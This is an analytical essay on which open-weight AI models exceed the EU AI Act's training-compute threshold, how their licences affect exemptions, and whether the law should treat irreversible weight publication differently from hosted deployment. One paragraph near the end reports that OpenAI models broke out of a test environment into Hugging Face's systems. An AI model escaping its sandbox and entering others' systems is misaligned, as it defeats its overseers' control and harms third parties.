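| Position | Model | Weights published | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly above | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | High | Llama 3.1 Community License |
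| Clearly above | Grok-2 | August 2025 | Not used in the estimate | Not used in the estimate | 3.0 × 10^25 | High | Grok 2 Community License |
| Clearly above | Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | High | NVIDIA Open Model License |
| Probably above | Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | Unknown | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low | Mistral Research License |
| Probably above | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | Unknown | 1.9 × 10^25 | Depends on the token count | Kimi K3 License |
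| Near the line | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | Unrestricted |
| Unknown | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | No estimate | None | Unrestricted |

### Models above the line

Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP among recent releases from companies with enough chips, the top scorers on benchmarks and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face. Its list, as of mid-2025, has 33 models, nearly all closed. Epoch AI thought another 22 were below the threshold but could not rule them out.

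Anyone can check the figures for Llama and Nemotron, because Meta and Nvidia published both the size of the model and the amount of training data. For Llama 3.1 405B, the usual formula gives:

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The same calculation gives 1.8 × 10^25 for Nemotron-4 340B. Both models are dense, so the calculation includes every parameter. The Commission allows a 30% error in such estimates, but even an error that large would leave both models above the threshold.

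xAI has said less about Grok-2, so Epoch AI worked from the length of the training run, the available hardware and public statements by the company and Elon Musk. It nevertheless labels the estimate as high precision. xAI published the weights on 23 August 2025, about a year after it first offered the model to users.

The estimate for Mistral Large 2 is much weaker. Epoch AI combined what it knew about the previous Mistral Large and the company's computers with an estimate from benchmark scores. It makes such estimates by plotting scores against compute for models whose compute it knows, then reading off the compute that a given score implies. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 72B above the line, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was below it, at 7.9 × 10^24.

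An error of that size could also put Mistral Large 2 below the line. With 123 billion parameters, the model crosses the line if it was trained on about 13.6 trillion tokens or more. Meta used 15.6 trillion for a model it released the same month, so Mistral may well have used that many, but this evidence is circumstantial.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train Pangu Ultra, but Huawei announced the model for its commercial customers and not as a public download. Pangu Ultra therefore does not count as an open-weight release, although Huawei has published the weights of other Pangu models.

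Llama 4 Behemoth would be the largest open-weight model on the list, at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, if Meta released it. Epoch AI listed it as still in training, and Meta does not appear to have published the weights since. In April 2025, Meta published two much smaller models, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, which it said it had distilled from Behemoth. Each has 17 billion active parameters, and Meta trained them on about 22 trillion and 40 trillion tokens respectively, so by the formula their training took 2.2 × 10^24 and 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Behemoth is far above the line, but under the Commission's rule on distillation its compute does not count toward either smaller model, so both fall below it.

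Epoch AI does not count modified versions of a model separately, which mostly matches the Commission's approach. For example, the American research institute Ai2 fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B and published the result as Tülu 3 405B. Under the Commission's one-third rule, Ai2 would have become the provider of a new model only if its fine-tuning had used more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

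According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3.3 × 10^13 = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI gives the same figure, so its estimate evidently covers pre-training and little else. The model is 3 × 10^23 FLOP (about 3%) short of the threshold, a gap that training on one trillion more tokens would have closed.

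The formula is too rough to settle a gap this small. It leaves out most of the computation in attention, the mechanism that relates a token to the text before it. *DeepSeek-V4* gives enough detail to estimate that computation roughly. Each of the model's 61 layers has 128 attention heads, and each head works with vectors of 512 numbers. Relating a token to one earlier item therefore takes about 260,000 operations in each layer (128 × 512 × 4).

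Every layer attends to the 128 most recent tokens, which adds about 2 × 10^23 FLOP over all of pre-training, including the backward pass. About half of the layers also attend to a compressed copy of earlier text, with one entry for every four tokens. With the 4,000-token sequences that DeepSeek used at the start of training, this could add another 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The 49 billion active parameters probably include about 0.9 billion that store a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Looking up a vector takes almost no arithmetic, so leaving these parameters out lowers the total by about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. With all three adjustments, pre-training took somewhere between 9.7 × 10^24 and 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is still unclear whether the model crossed the 10^25 threshold.

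DeepSeek's later training probably determines whether its model crosses the line. The company first turned the pre-trained model into separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. It fine-tuned each one and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Finally, it trained a single model to combine the specialists' abilities by having it write its own answers and learn to match the probabilities the specialists assigned to them.

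DeepSeek's earlier R1 model gives a rough idea of how much compute such training takes. Epoch AI estimates a total of 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the May 2025 version of R1, while the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 for the pre-training of V3, the model R1 was built on. The difference of 7 × 10^23 is more than twice the extra compute that would put V4 Pro over the line. If later training made up the same share of the total for V4 Pro as for R1, V4 Pro's total would be about 1.2 × 10^25.

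But some of this training may not count. DeepSeek could invoke the exclusion for distillation by arguing that its specialists are separate models. The argument seems weak, because DeepSeek made the specialists from the same pre-trained model and they are no larger than the final model, so they look more like a stage in its development.

If the Commission accepted the argument anyway, only the last stage would count. Each token takes about eight operations per parameter, two to generate it and six to train on it. Excluding attention compute, the last stage would have needed about 760 billion tokens to put the model over the threshold.

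V4 Pro is therefore slightly more likely to be above the line than below it. Given the 30% tolerance, DeepSeek could in good faith have reported a total below 10^25. Even if it had to notify the Commission, it could argue that V4 Pro does not match the most advanced models. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model about three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, but doesn't give the number of training tokens. Neither the launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), nor the abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives that number. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes the training in detail but also omits the total.

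*Kimi K3*, Diogenes's study notes on the technical report, gives a more exact figure of 104.2 billion active parameters. At that size, the model crosses the line at 16 trillion training tokens. The table shows how much compute different amounts of data would require, excluding any later training.

| Training tokens | Reason to consider this number | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | Moonshot used this many for Kimi K2 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
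| 16 trillion | Kimi K3 crosses the line | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 30 trillion | Kimi K2.5 had about this many in total | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 33 trillion | DeepSeek used this many for V4 Pro | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 50 trillion | Kimi K2 had the same ratio of tokens to active parameters | 3.2 × 10^25 |

The most natural guess for K3's training data seems to be 30 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), and then used roughly 15 trillion more to turn it into Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for K2.5 fits that total. K3 has three times as many active parameters as K2.5, so Moonshot would have had to train it on only about half as much data to keep it below the line.

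Moonshot might have decided that a larger model needed less data than its old ratio of tokens to parameters implied. Neurohive reports that Moonshot reconsidered that ratio, and the company says K3's training made about 2.5 times better use of compute than K2's.

Later training makes K3 more likely to cross the line. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine expert models, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort, and then merged their abilities into one model. It also used earlier Kimi models to write examples for fine-tuning, and the compute used to generate them counts unless the examples are public. Even if Moonshot pre-trained K3 on only 15.5 trillion tokens, that would leave it 3 × 10^23 FLOP below the line, about the same gap as for V4 Pro.

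K3 also shows how published weights help outsiders estimate compute. Before the weights came out, a commenter on *on kimi k3 its capabilities and related discontents* guessed that the model had about 65 billion active parameters, based on the number of experts it used for each token. At that size, it would have needed almost 26 trillion training tokens to cross the line. The guess was too low because two experts that every token passes through turned out to be very large. Outsiders now know the model's size, but they can't determine from the weights how much data Moonshot used.

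If the presumption applies, Moonshot would find it harder than DeepSeek to argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. Moonshot concedes that K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but says it outperformed every other model in the comparison, including closed ones. Moonshot could point out that British and American government testers found a larger gap in hacking.

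### Models below the line and models without an estimate

Between July 2025 and January 2026, the leading open-weight developers mostly trained their models with about half the threshold compute. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek V3.2, 4.4 × 10^24 for Z.ai's GLM-4.7, 4.8 × 10^24 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 4.9 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Kimi K2.5 used the most, at 5.8 × 10^24. V4 Pro came within 3% of the threshold in April 2026, and K3 probably crossed it in July.

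Open models improved so much while staying below the line partly because developers changed their design. Meta and Nvidia trained dense models in 2024, so each token passed through all of their hundreds of billions of parameters. The newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. V4 Pro has almost four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but uses about an eighth as many for each token, so DeepSeek could train it on twice as much data with a quarter of the compute.

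The models that clearly cross the line are therefore not the strongest. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, while the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129. Yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, more than six times as much as K2.5. K2.5 also comes close to GPT-5, which scores 150 and may have taken 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, though Epoch AI calls that figure speculative. The presumption applies to Llama 3.1 405B because of the compute Meta used in 2024, and it will probably never apply to K2.5.

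The same thing has happened within DeepSeek's own range. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that the base version of this later model performs on a par with V4 Pro's. The model uses only 8 or 16 billion parameters for each token, and even at 16 billion it would need 104 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. If DeepSeek used about as much data as for V4 Pro, training took at most 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. The presumption of systemic risk therefore almost certainly does not apply, though the Commission could still designate the model.

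Epoch AI gives no estimate for GLM-5.2, an important gap because government testers found it to be among the strongest open models at hacking. There are no figures for Kimi K2.6 or Kimi K2.7 Code either. But if Moonshot built them by continuing to train K2.5, as their names suggest, either would have needed the equivalent of about 22 trillion more tokens to cross the line, which seems unlikely for updates released within five months.

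Some models with estimates above the line are missing from the table because their developers have kept the weights private. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and lists both it and the later Qwen3.7-Max as available only through an interface. Qwen 3.8 Max would be relevant here only if Alibaba published its weights. Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would exceed every model in the table by a wide margin. Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would publish Grok 3's weights in about six months. If it does, Grok 3 will be an open-weight model above the line under any method of counting, even if the EU raises the threshold to 10^26.

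Whether a new release such as Mistral Large 4 or Amazon's Ergo crosses the line depends on its active parameters and training tokens, not its total parameters. A model with a trillion parameters crosses at 42 trillion tokens if 40 billion parameters are active, but at 17 trillion if 100 billion are. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the answer depends mainly on whether Moonshot continued training from K3. If it did, K3's compute counts toward the new model, so K3.1 Pro is above the line if K3 is.

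### Whether their licences would have earned the relief

Most of these models would not get the open-source relief even if the Act extended it to models with systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it limits use to research, restricts use once a company has a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Llama 3.1's licence requires companies to ask Meta for a separate licence if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. This affects only a handful of companies, but it is a restriction based on the number of users. Mistral's research licence does not allow commercial use, which requires a separate agreement. The Grok-2 licence allows fine-tuning but forbids using the model or its outputs to train other large models. The guidelines do not mention that restriction, but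 it is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a licence allow free use and modification.

Kimi K3's licence fails too. Businesses that sell access to hosted models need a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if they and their affiliates earn more than $20 million in any twelve months (Willison, 2026). *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) had reported that the licence was a modified version of MIT, a very permissive open-source licence. But Willison notes that the licence no longer uses that name, and that Moonshot itself calls the model "open weight", not "open source".

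That leaves Nemotron-4 340B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nvidia's licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute Nemotron, including commercially, so it probably meets the Act's conditions. Epoch AI lists V4 Pro as open for unrestricted use. This label is not a legal assessment, but DeepSeek has also published the architecture in detail, and people can run the model without paying the company. DeepSeek's paid service should not count against V4 Pro as long as the free version is the same model.

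Of the six models above or near the line, the exclusion therefore makes a difference for at most two. Without it, Nvidia would be exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative, and so would DeepSeek if V4 Pro is above the line. The frontier duties would still apply to every model above the line.

The classification matters most to DeepSeek. If V4 Pro meets the open-source conditions, a 3% difference in compute takes DeepSeek across the line, from two duties to all nine. Moonshot already had five because of its licence, so crossing the line by doubling its compute would add only four.

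Developers might choose freer licences if models above the line could keep the exemption. Moonshot probably wouldn't, since agreements with large hosting companies may be worth far more to it than savings on paperwork. Meta might find it easier to drop its 700-million-user limit, because the limit affects so few companies. But nothing suggests that the Act's exclusion influenced either licence, and Meta used a similar limit for Llama 2 in July 2023, before negotiators agreed on any exemption.

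### Which duties apply now and who has signed up

The table combines the licences, the dates and the first list of Code of Practice signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025.

| Model | Licence would earn the relief | Provider must comply | Provider and the Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | By August 2027 | Meta refused to sign |
| Grok-2 | Probably not | Probably by August 2027 | xAI signed |
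| Nemotron-4 340B | Probably | By August 2027 | Nvidia was not on the list |
| Mistral Large 2 | No | By August 2027, if above the line | Mistral signed |
| Kimi K3 | No | Now, if above the line | Moonshot was not on the list |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Probably | Now, if above the line | DeepSeek was not on the list |

xAI published Grok-2's weights three weeks after the cut-off of 2 August 2025. But it had offered the same model as a service since 2024, so it can probably claim the longer deadline meant for older models. The open-weight release would then get the extra time too, even though it came after the cut-off and xAI can't undo it.

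Moonshot and DeepSeek have no transition period. Moonshot published K3's weights only six days before the Commission gained the power to fine providers.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, while Mistral signed the whole Code. Amazon, Google and OpenAI, which have also published weights, signed the whole Code as well. Meta said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Since the Code is voluntary, the absence of a signature is no evidence that Nvidia, Moonshot or DeepSeek is breaking the law, but it leaves the public with less information about how each intends to comply.

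Public information does not show whether any of these six developers has notified the Commission of a model above the line. The Act does not require providers to announce a notification, and the Commission does not appear to have published its list of models with systemic risk. It also does not appear to have named the providers that received the AI Office's information requests of August 2026, so the public cannot tell whether Moonshot or DeepSeek was among them.

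Shortly before K3's weights came out, the essay *on kimi k3 its capabilities and related discontents* predicted that Moonshot would ignore the EU's rules in practice and that the EU would do nothing about it for now. This is one commentator's guess, and the available evidence cannot confirm it, because outsiders could not distinguish a developer that had ignored the rules from one that had notified the Commission in confidence.

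## The charge that the law treats irreversible release like closed deployment

Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o are both above the Act's compute threshold, and the Act gives the two companies the same duties for models with systemic risk. OpenAI could undo its faulty GPT-4o update on its own servers, but Meta could not do that with Llama 3.1 because it doesn't control the copies people have downloaded. In practice, the duties demand more of a company that publishes weights, mainly before release. But no regulator has to approve the release, and the Commission can do little about it afterwards.

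### The argument and its two versions

The charge has four steps:

1. The same compute threshold triggers the same duties for open and closed models.
2. A provider can change or switch off a model it hosts, but nobody can recall published weights.
3. A law about large-scale risks should not treat a release that nobody can undo like one that the provider can undo at any time.
4. The Act's equal treatment of open and closed models is therefore wrong.

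Step 1 describes the trigger accurately. The European Commission's guidelines cite recital 97, under which a provider can place a model on the market through an API, a software library, a direct download or a physical copy. All of these count equally, and Annex XIII does not include the method of release in its criteria for designation.

Critics who accept all four steps can still disagree about how the law errs. Some would say it is too lenient on open release, because a company that can't undo a release should face a stricter test than one that can correct its mistakes. Others would say it is too hard on open developers, because it expects them to monitor, repair and withdraw models they no longer control.

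The four-step argument is reconstructed from narrower complaints. *Taxonomy to Regulation* came close to calling the Act lenient when it argued that the open-source exceptions weaken it, but it did not object to equal treatment above the threshold. EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Stability AI and other open developers made the opposite complaint in 2023, but they were criticising Parliament's draft, which had no tiers. Meta's objections to the Code of Practice could apply equally to a closed provider.

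Both complaints could be correct, since the law might require too little of an open developer before release and too much afterwards. They conflict only if critics want to fix this by moving the threshold, because one group would lower it for open models and the other would raise it.

### Two identical models, one hosted and one published

Suppose two companies each use 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train identical models. The hosting company keeps the weights and sells access through an interface. The publishing company puts the weights online under a permissive licence. Both release their models in 2027 and follow the Code of Practice.

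| Stage | Hosting company | Publishing company |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10^25 FLOP | Same deadline |
| Testing before release | Full assessment, including attacks that outsiders could attempt through the interface | Full assessment, including retraining the model to remove its safeguards |
| Mitigation | Can also filter requests, ban users and fix faults later | Must rely mainly on the training data, the model itself and the timing of release |
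| Security | Must protect the weights for as long as it keeps them | Must protect the weights until it publishes them |
| Monitoring | Can study its own usage records | Must rely mostly on public sources and reports from users |
| Incident response | Same reporting deadlines; can restrict or shut down the model | Same reporting deadlines; can release a corrected version, but old copies remain |
| Commission request to withdraw | Can end all access within hours | Can stop its own distribution, but copies remain in use |

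At most stages, the two companies have the same duty but different means of meeting it. The main exception is security, where the publishing company's duty ends at release.

Both companies should notify the Commission before the main training run, so the Commission may know about each model months before anyone can use it. It then receives two documents under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. One is a framework describing in general terms how the company manages systemic risk. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before release and give it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, so the AI Office should have it about a week before the model comes out.

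The other document, the Model Report, matters more because in it the company must explain why it considers this particular model's risks acceptable. The report isn't due until the day of release. A company can deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim version with its main reasons for proceeding. Neither company has to wait for the AI Office to respond before releasing its model.

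The Code offers the extension for both hosted models and open releases. It is reasonable for a hosted model, because the company can suspend access if the AI Office reads the full report three weeks after release and finds a serious error. A company that has published the weights cannot. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has had more than three million downloads a month. At that rate, a model's weights would be downloaded about two million times in three weeks, although many of those downloads would be repeats.

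### Where the method of release counts

The Act's binding text requires providers to consider how they release a model. Article 55(1)(b), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources", that may come from a model's development, its placing on the market or its use. Publishing weights is one way to place a model on the market, so a company that does this has to assess the risks of that choice.

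Recital 110 supports this reading. It lists "release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk, along with a model's autonomy, reliability and access to tools. It does not specify how much weight each factor should have, or state that open release always increases risk. A provider could use the recital to argue that publication reduces some risks, but would have more trouble arguing that removable guardrails do.

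*Recital 112*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, says that early notification helps the AI Office prepare for models with systemic risk and start talking to their providers. It adds that this information is especially important for planned open-source releases, because compliance measures "may be more difficult to implement" afterwards. This is the Act's clearest acknowledgement that an open release limits what a provider can do later.

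However, lawmakers did not follow the recital with a stricter rule. The notification deadline is the same for every model, and the European Commission's list of what to include does not cover the provider's release plans. The Commission could therefore learn that a company will cross the threshold without learning that it intends to publish the weights, even though that intention is what makes early notice so valuable. An extra question on the notification form would solve this. The recital also mentions only open-source releases, although weights under a restrictive licence are just as hard to recall.

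The Code goes further than the recitals. It lists a model's release and distribution strategy as a possible source of systemic risk, along with the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model. Safeguards must suit the release method, which includes withstanding pressure such as fine-tuning attacks. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must also leave a safety margin in case people circumvent or deactivate its safeguards.

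These rules could lead to opposite decisions about the two identical models. Suppose that without safeguards, either model would help criminals carry out 50 serious cyberattacks a year. The hosting company shows that its filters and account bans would prevent 90% of them, which leaves five. The publishing company cannot count on filters that users can switch off, and its model's trained refusals may not survive retraining, so it has to plan for close to 50. If both companies had set their limit at ten attacks a year, only the hosting company could go ahead.

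These numbers are invented, and real estimates are far less precise. The Code even accepts ratings in words, such as "moderate". The difference between the companies would also shrink if attackers often got past the hosting company's filters, as they do with many closed models. But the example shows how identical duties can affect open and closed releases differently. Under the Code, a company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, which is harder to show for a dangerous model if the release is open. So step 3 of the charge is less of a problem for the Act than it first appears.

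Each company sets its own limit, which weakens this answer. It must describe and justify the limit to the AI Office, but the Code contains no figure for acceptable risk. The Code requires companies to sort the main risks into tiers defined by a model's capabilities, and allows them to add other measures such as risk estimates. If both companies used capabilities alone, their models would fall into the same tier. The difference in release would then matter only if the publishing company admitted that its safeguards were weaker.

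A company could also host a model first and publish its weights later, as xAI did with Grok-2. Publishing the weights would then not count as placing the model on the market again. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should make thorough assessments before "key decisions in the lifecycle of the model", which surely include an irreversible release. The Code also requires a company to update its Model Report if the model's use or the possibilities open to it change materially. But the company has to finish the update before release only if it has deliberately changed the model. A company that published exactly the weights it had been hosting might claim it had changed nothing. The AI Office would have a good argument against that claim, but it would be safer for the Code to require explicitly that companies finish the update before publishing the weights.

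### Why security ends at publication

The security rules look odd when the two companies are compared. The hosting company must at least prepare for outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation, while the publishing company gives the same file to everyone, including those attackers.

The Act leaves room for the Code's rule that protection ends once the model's weights are public, because under recital 115 providers should protect the model "along the entire model lifecycle" only "if appropriate" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 115*).

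The rule makes sense if the publishing company has already shown that the world can safely have its weights. The stricter duty on the hosting company is then fair, because that company has not shown that its weights would be safe in criminals' hands. But if the publishing company's assessment was poor, publication relieves it of an expensive duty just as the risk rises. The Code also exempts any less capable model, including those of other companies, from security measures once a stronger model's weights are public. Much therefore depends on an assessment that the AI Office may not have read by the day of release.

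### Duties that are harder to perform without the servers

The Code does not require open developers to record what every user asks, a rule they could reasonably complain about. It requires companies to gather information about a model after release and lists suitable methods. These include logging and analysing requests, collecting feedback, paying people to report faults, and searching code repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse. A company must monitor the model inside AI systems only if it runs those systems itself. A company that publishes its model will probably learn less than one that hosts it, but it can still comply.

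The Code is more lenient towards the publishing company in one respect. It requires this monitoring only until the company retires the model from the market. Retiring a hosted model ends its use, but after the publishing company takes down its download page, thousands of people may go on using their copies for years. The Code no longer requires the company to monitor those copies.

Incident reports could cause the opposite problem. After the first report on a serious incident, a company must send the AI Office an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. To resolve the incident, it must take corrective measures, including some that mitigate the systemic risks involved. A company with a closed model can block the users responsible or change the model. A company that has published its model may have no effective measure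 left if a criminal group keeps using a modified copy. Read strictly, the Code would then require about 13 updates a year indefinitely. The AI Office could avoid this by accepting measures that an open provider can take, such as publishing a corrected version and warning the companies that host the old one.

The Act itself also leaves unclear how long an open provider's duties last. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, which it says includes the model's use as well as its time on the market. On that view, the duties could continue for as long as anyone runs a copy. A reasonable regulator would presumably expect less from the provider of a ten-year-old model that nobody considers dangerous, but the guidelines do not cover this case.

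In July 2026, lawmakers dealt with a similar problem more directly in the Digital Omnibus, which banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, including systems whose providers fail to take reasonable measures against such use. According to recital 12 of the amending regulation, a provider must correct reported misuse only where this is reasonable for the particular system, taking into account how it was released, "such as open-source releases". The recital mentions further measures for providers who keep effective control, for instance through a web interface. Preventive measures should also withstand foreseeable workarounds that do not require significant technical modification, so providers presumably need not guard against most retraining.

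Lawmakers added no such explanation for models with systemic risk. The difference may be deliberate. A provider that publishes an image generator can plausibly say that it took reasonable precautions and that others removed them. The frontier duties are meant to prevent harm on a much larger scale, so lawmakers have more reason to expect providers to plan for retraining. But lawmakers also may not have considered the question in 2026, since the Omnibus did not change the frontier duties.

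A company that hosts its model also has to keep paying for security. Whenever it deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines its earlier safety case, it must complete a new assessment before customers get the new version. A company that publishes one set of weights and never changes it avoids much of this work. So it is hard to argue that the law burdens open developers more overall, at least if they follow the Code. The argument is strongest for a company whose published model is already involved in a serious incident.

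Companies that don't sign the Code have less certainty, because they lack its explicit allowance for reporting incidents only to the best of their knowledge. Most of the detailed rules on published weights are in the Code, which Meta, Nvidia, Moonshot and DeepSeek have not signed, according to the European Commission's list. Article 55 still requires these companies to assess how their release method affects risk, but they have not accepted the Code's methods for doing so.

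### What a withdrawal request can reach

The European Commission's strongest power over a model already on the market is in *Article 93*, which lets it request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can fine a provider that does not comply with these requests.

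Before making a request, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to take suitable measures, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Providers also have procedural rights borrowed from EU product safety law, according to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. These steps protect providers from hasty decisions. During negotiations, the provider of a hosted model can limit access to it, but people can keep downloading the weights of a published model unless the provider agrees to take them down.

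It is unclear what recalling a model would involve, because the European Commission's *Article 3* defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems but not for AI models. Recalling a system means taking measures "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, or aiming to take it out of service or disable it. Withdrawing one means taking measures aimed at preventing further supply. If the Commission applied these definitions to models by analogy, the company that published the model would have to make a serious attempt but would not have to succeed. It could delete its own copies from public websites, ask other websites to delete theirs, warn businesses that use the model and offer them a safer version.

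This reading would protect open providers from fines for failing to do something impossible. It would also confirm the part of the charge that is hardest to answer, because a provider could comply fully with the Commission's request while the dangerous copies stayed in circulation.

Article 93 also applies only to providers, so it does not cover most websites and cloud companies that host someone else's weights. They also fall outside the Act's definition of a distributor, which is limited to those who supply AI systems. Regulators have separate powers over AI systems, including ordering their withdrawal or recall, so they could act against companies that build a dangerous model into their products. But they would have to act on one product at a time, and this would not stop a criminal from running the model at home.

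The power to restrict a model could be much more useful before release. If the Commission knew that a company planned to publish a dangerous model, it could ask the company to keep the weights private or limit access to selected users. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release since August 2026. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that even models that companies never release may fall under the Act, which would support early intervention. But the Commission does not appear to have stopped a release this way yet, and a company might argue that there is nothing to restrict before a model is on the market.

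Early intervention also requires reliable information and enough staff, which the EU's small model evaluation unit may not have. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results, and to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market. Checking matters especially for open models, because removing a model from the market does not recover the copies already downloaded.

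### The case for a neutral threshold

Using the same threshold for all models has a practical advantage. A company can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but it may not decide how to release it until much later. If the threshold depended on the release method, the company would have to predict that decision, and the Commission would have to reclassify the model if the company changed its mind.

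A separate threshold for open models would also give companies a legal reason to choose one form of release over another. If the threshold were higher, a company could publish a model's weights to avoid testing it, and the law would reward the irreversible choice. If it were lower, developers of modest models might keep them private to avoid the extra duties, and the public would lose the benefits of openness. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as open, since a company can share weights with a few selected partners, publish them after six months, or let only verified researchers download them. Risk assessment can account for these differences, whereas a threshold can only sort models into two groups.

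Closed models can cause irreversible harm too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Andrš, OpenAI reported that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. By November, Uuk reports, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their security and risk assessments. A law that reserved its strictest duties for published weights would have placed lighter duties on these companies' closed models.

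The case for a simple compute threshold is weaker if the threshold stops working. The drafters of the Code's Safety and Security chapter warned, in a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, that the threshold might have been appropriate when the Act passed but might soon fail. But this is a reason to update the threshold for all models, not to set separate ones for open and closed models.

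California and New York also have no separate threshold for open weights. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It has no exemption or stricter tier for open weights. Under the law, deploying a model means making it available for others to use, copy or modify, which covers both hosting a model and publishing its weights. The security provisions concern unreleased weights. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, and the New York law does not exempt open weights either. The two imaginary models would be too small for both laws, as would every open-weight model with a compute estimate in the previous section's table. For larger models, a developer could probably meet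 the American and European rules with largely the same internal procedures. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research group that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the EU's Code but also on other sources, including SB 53.

None of these arguments explains why the EU has no waiting period before a company publishes weights. Lawmakers could keep the same threshold for all models and still require a company to deliver its full Model Report, say, 30 days before an irreversible release. The rule would apply once the company decided to publish, so nobody would have to predict that decision before training. It would not affect companies that only host their models, and the wait would be the same under any licence.

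Open developers could object that a month's delay would put them further behind closed competitors. This objection has some force, since leading open models already trail closed ones by several months on many tests. But Z.ai voluntarily delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, which suggests that a short wait is commercially viable. A more serious objection is that the AI Office may lack the staff to read the report in time. If nobody there examined it, the waiting period would delay useful models without making anyone safer.
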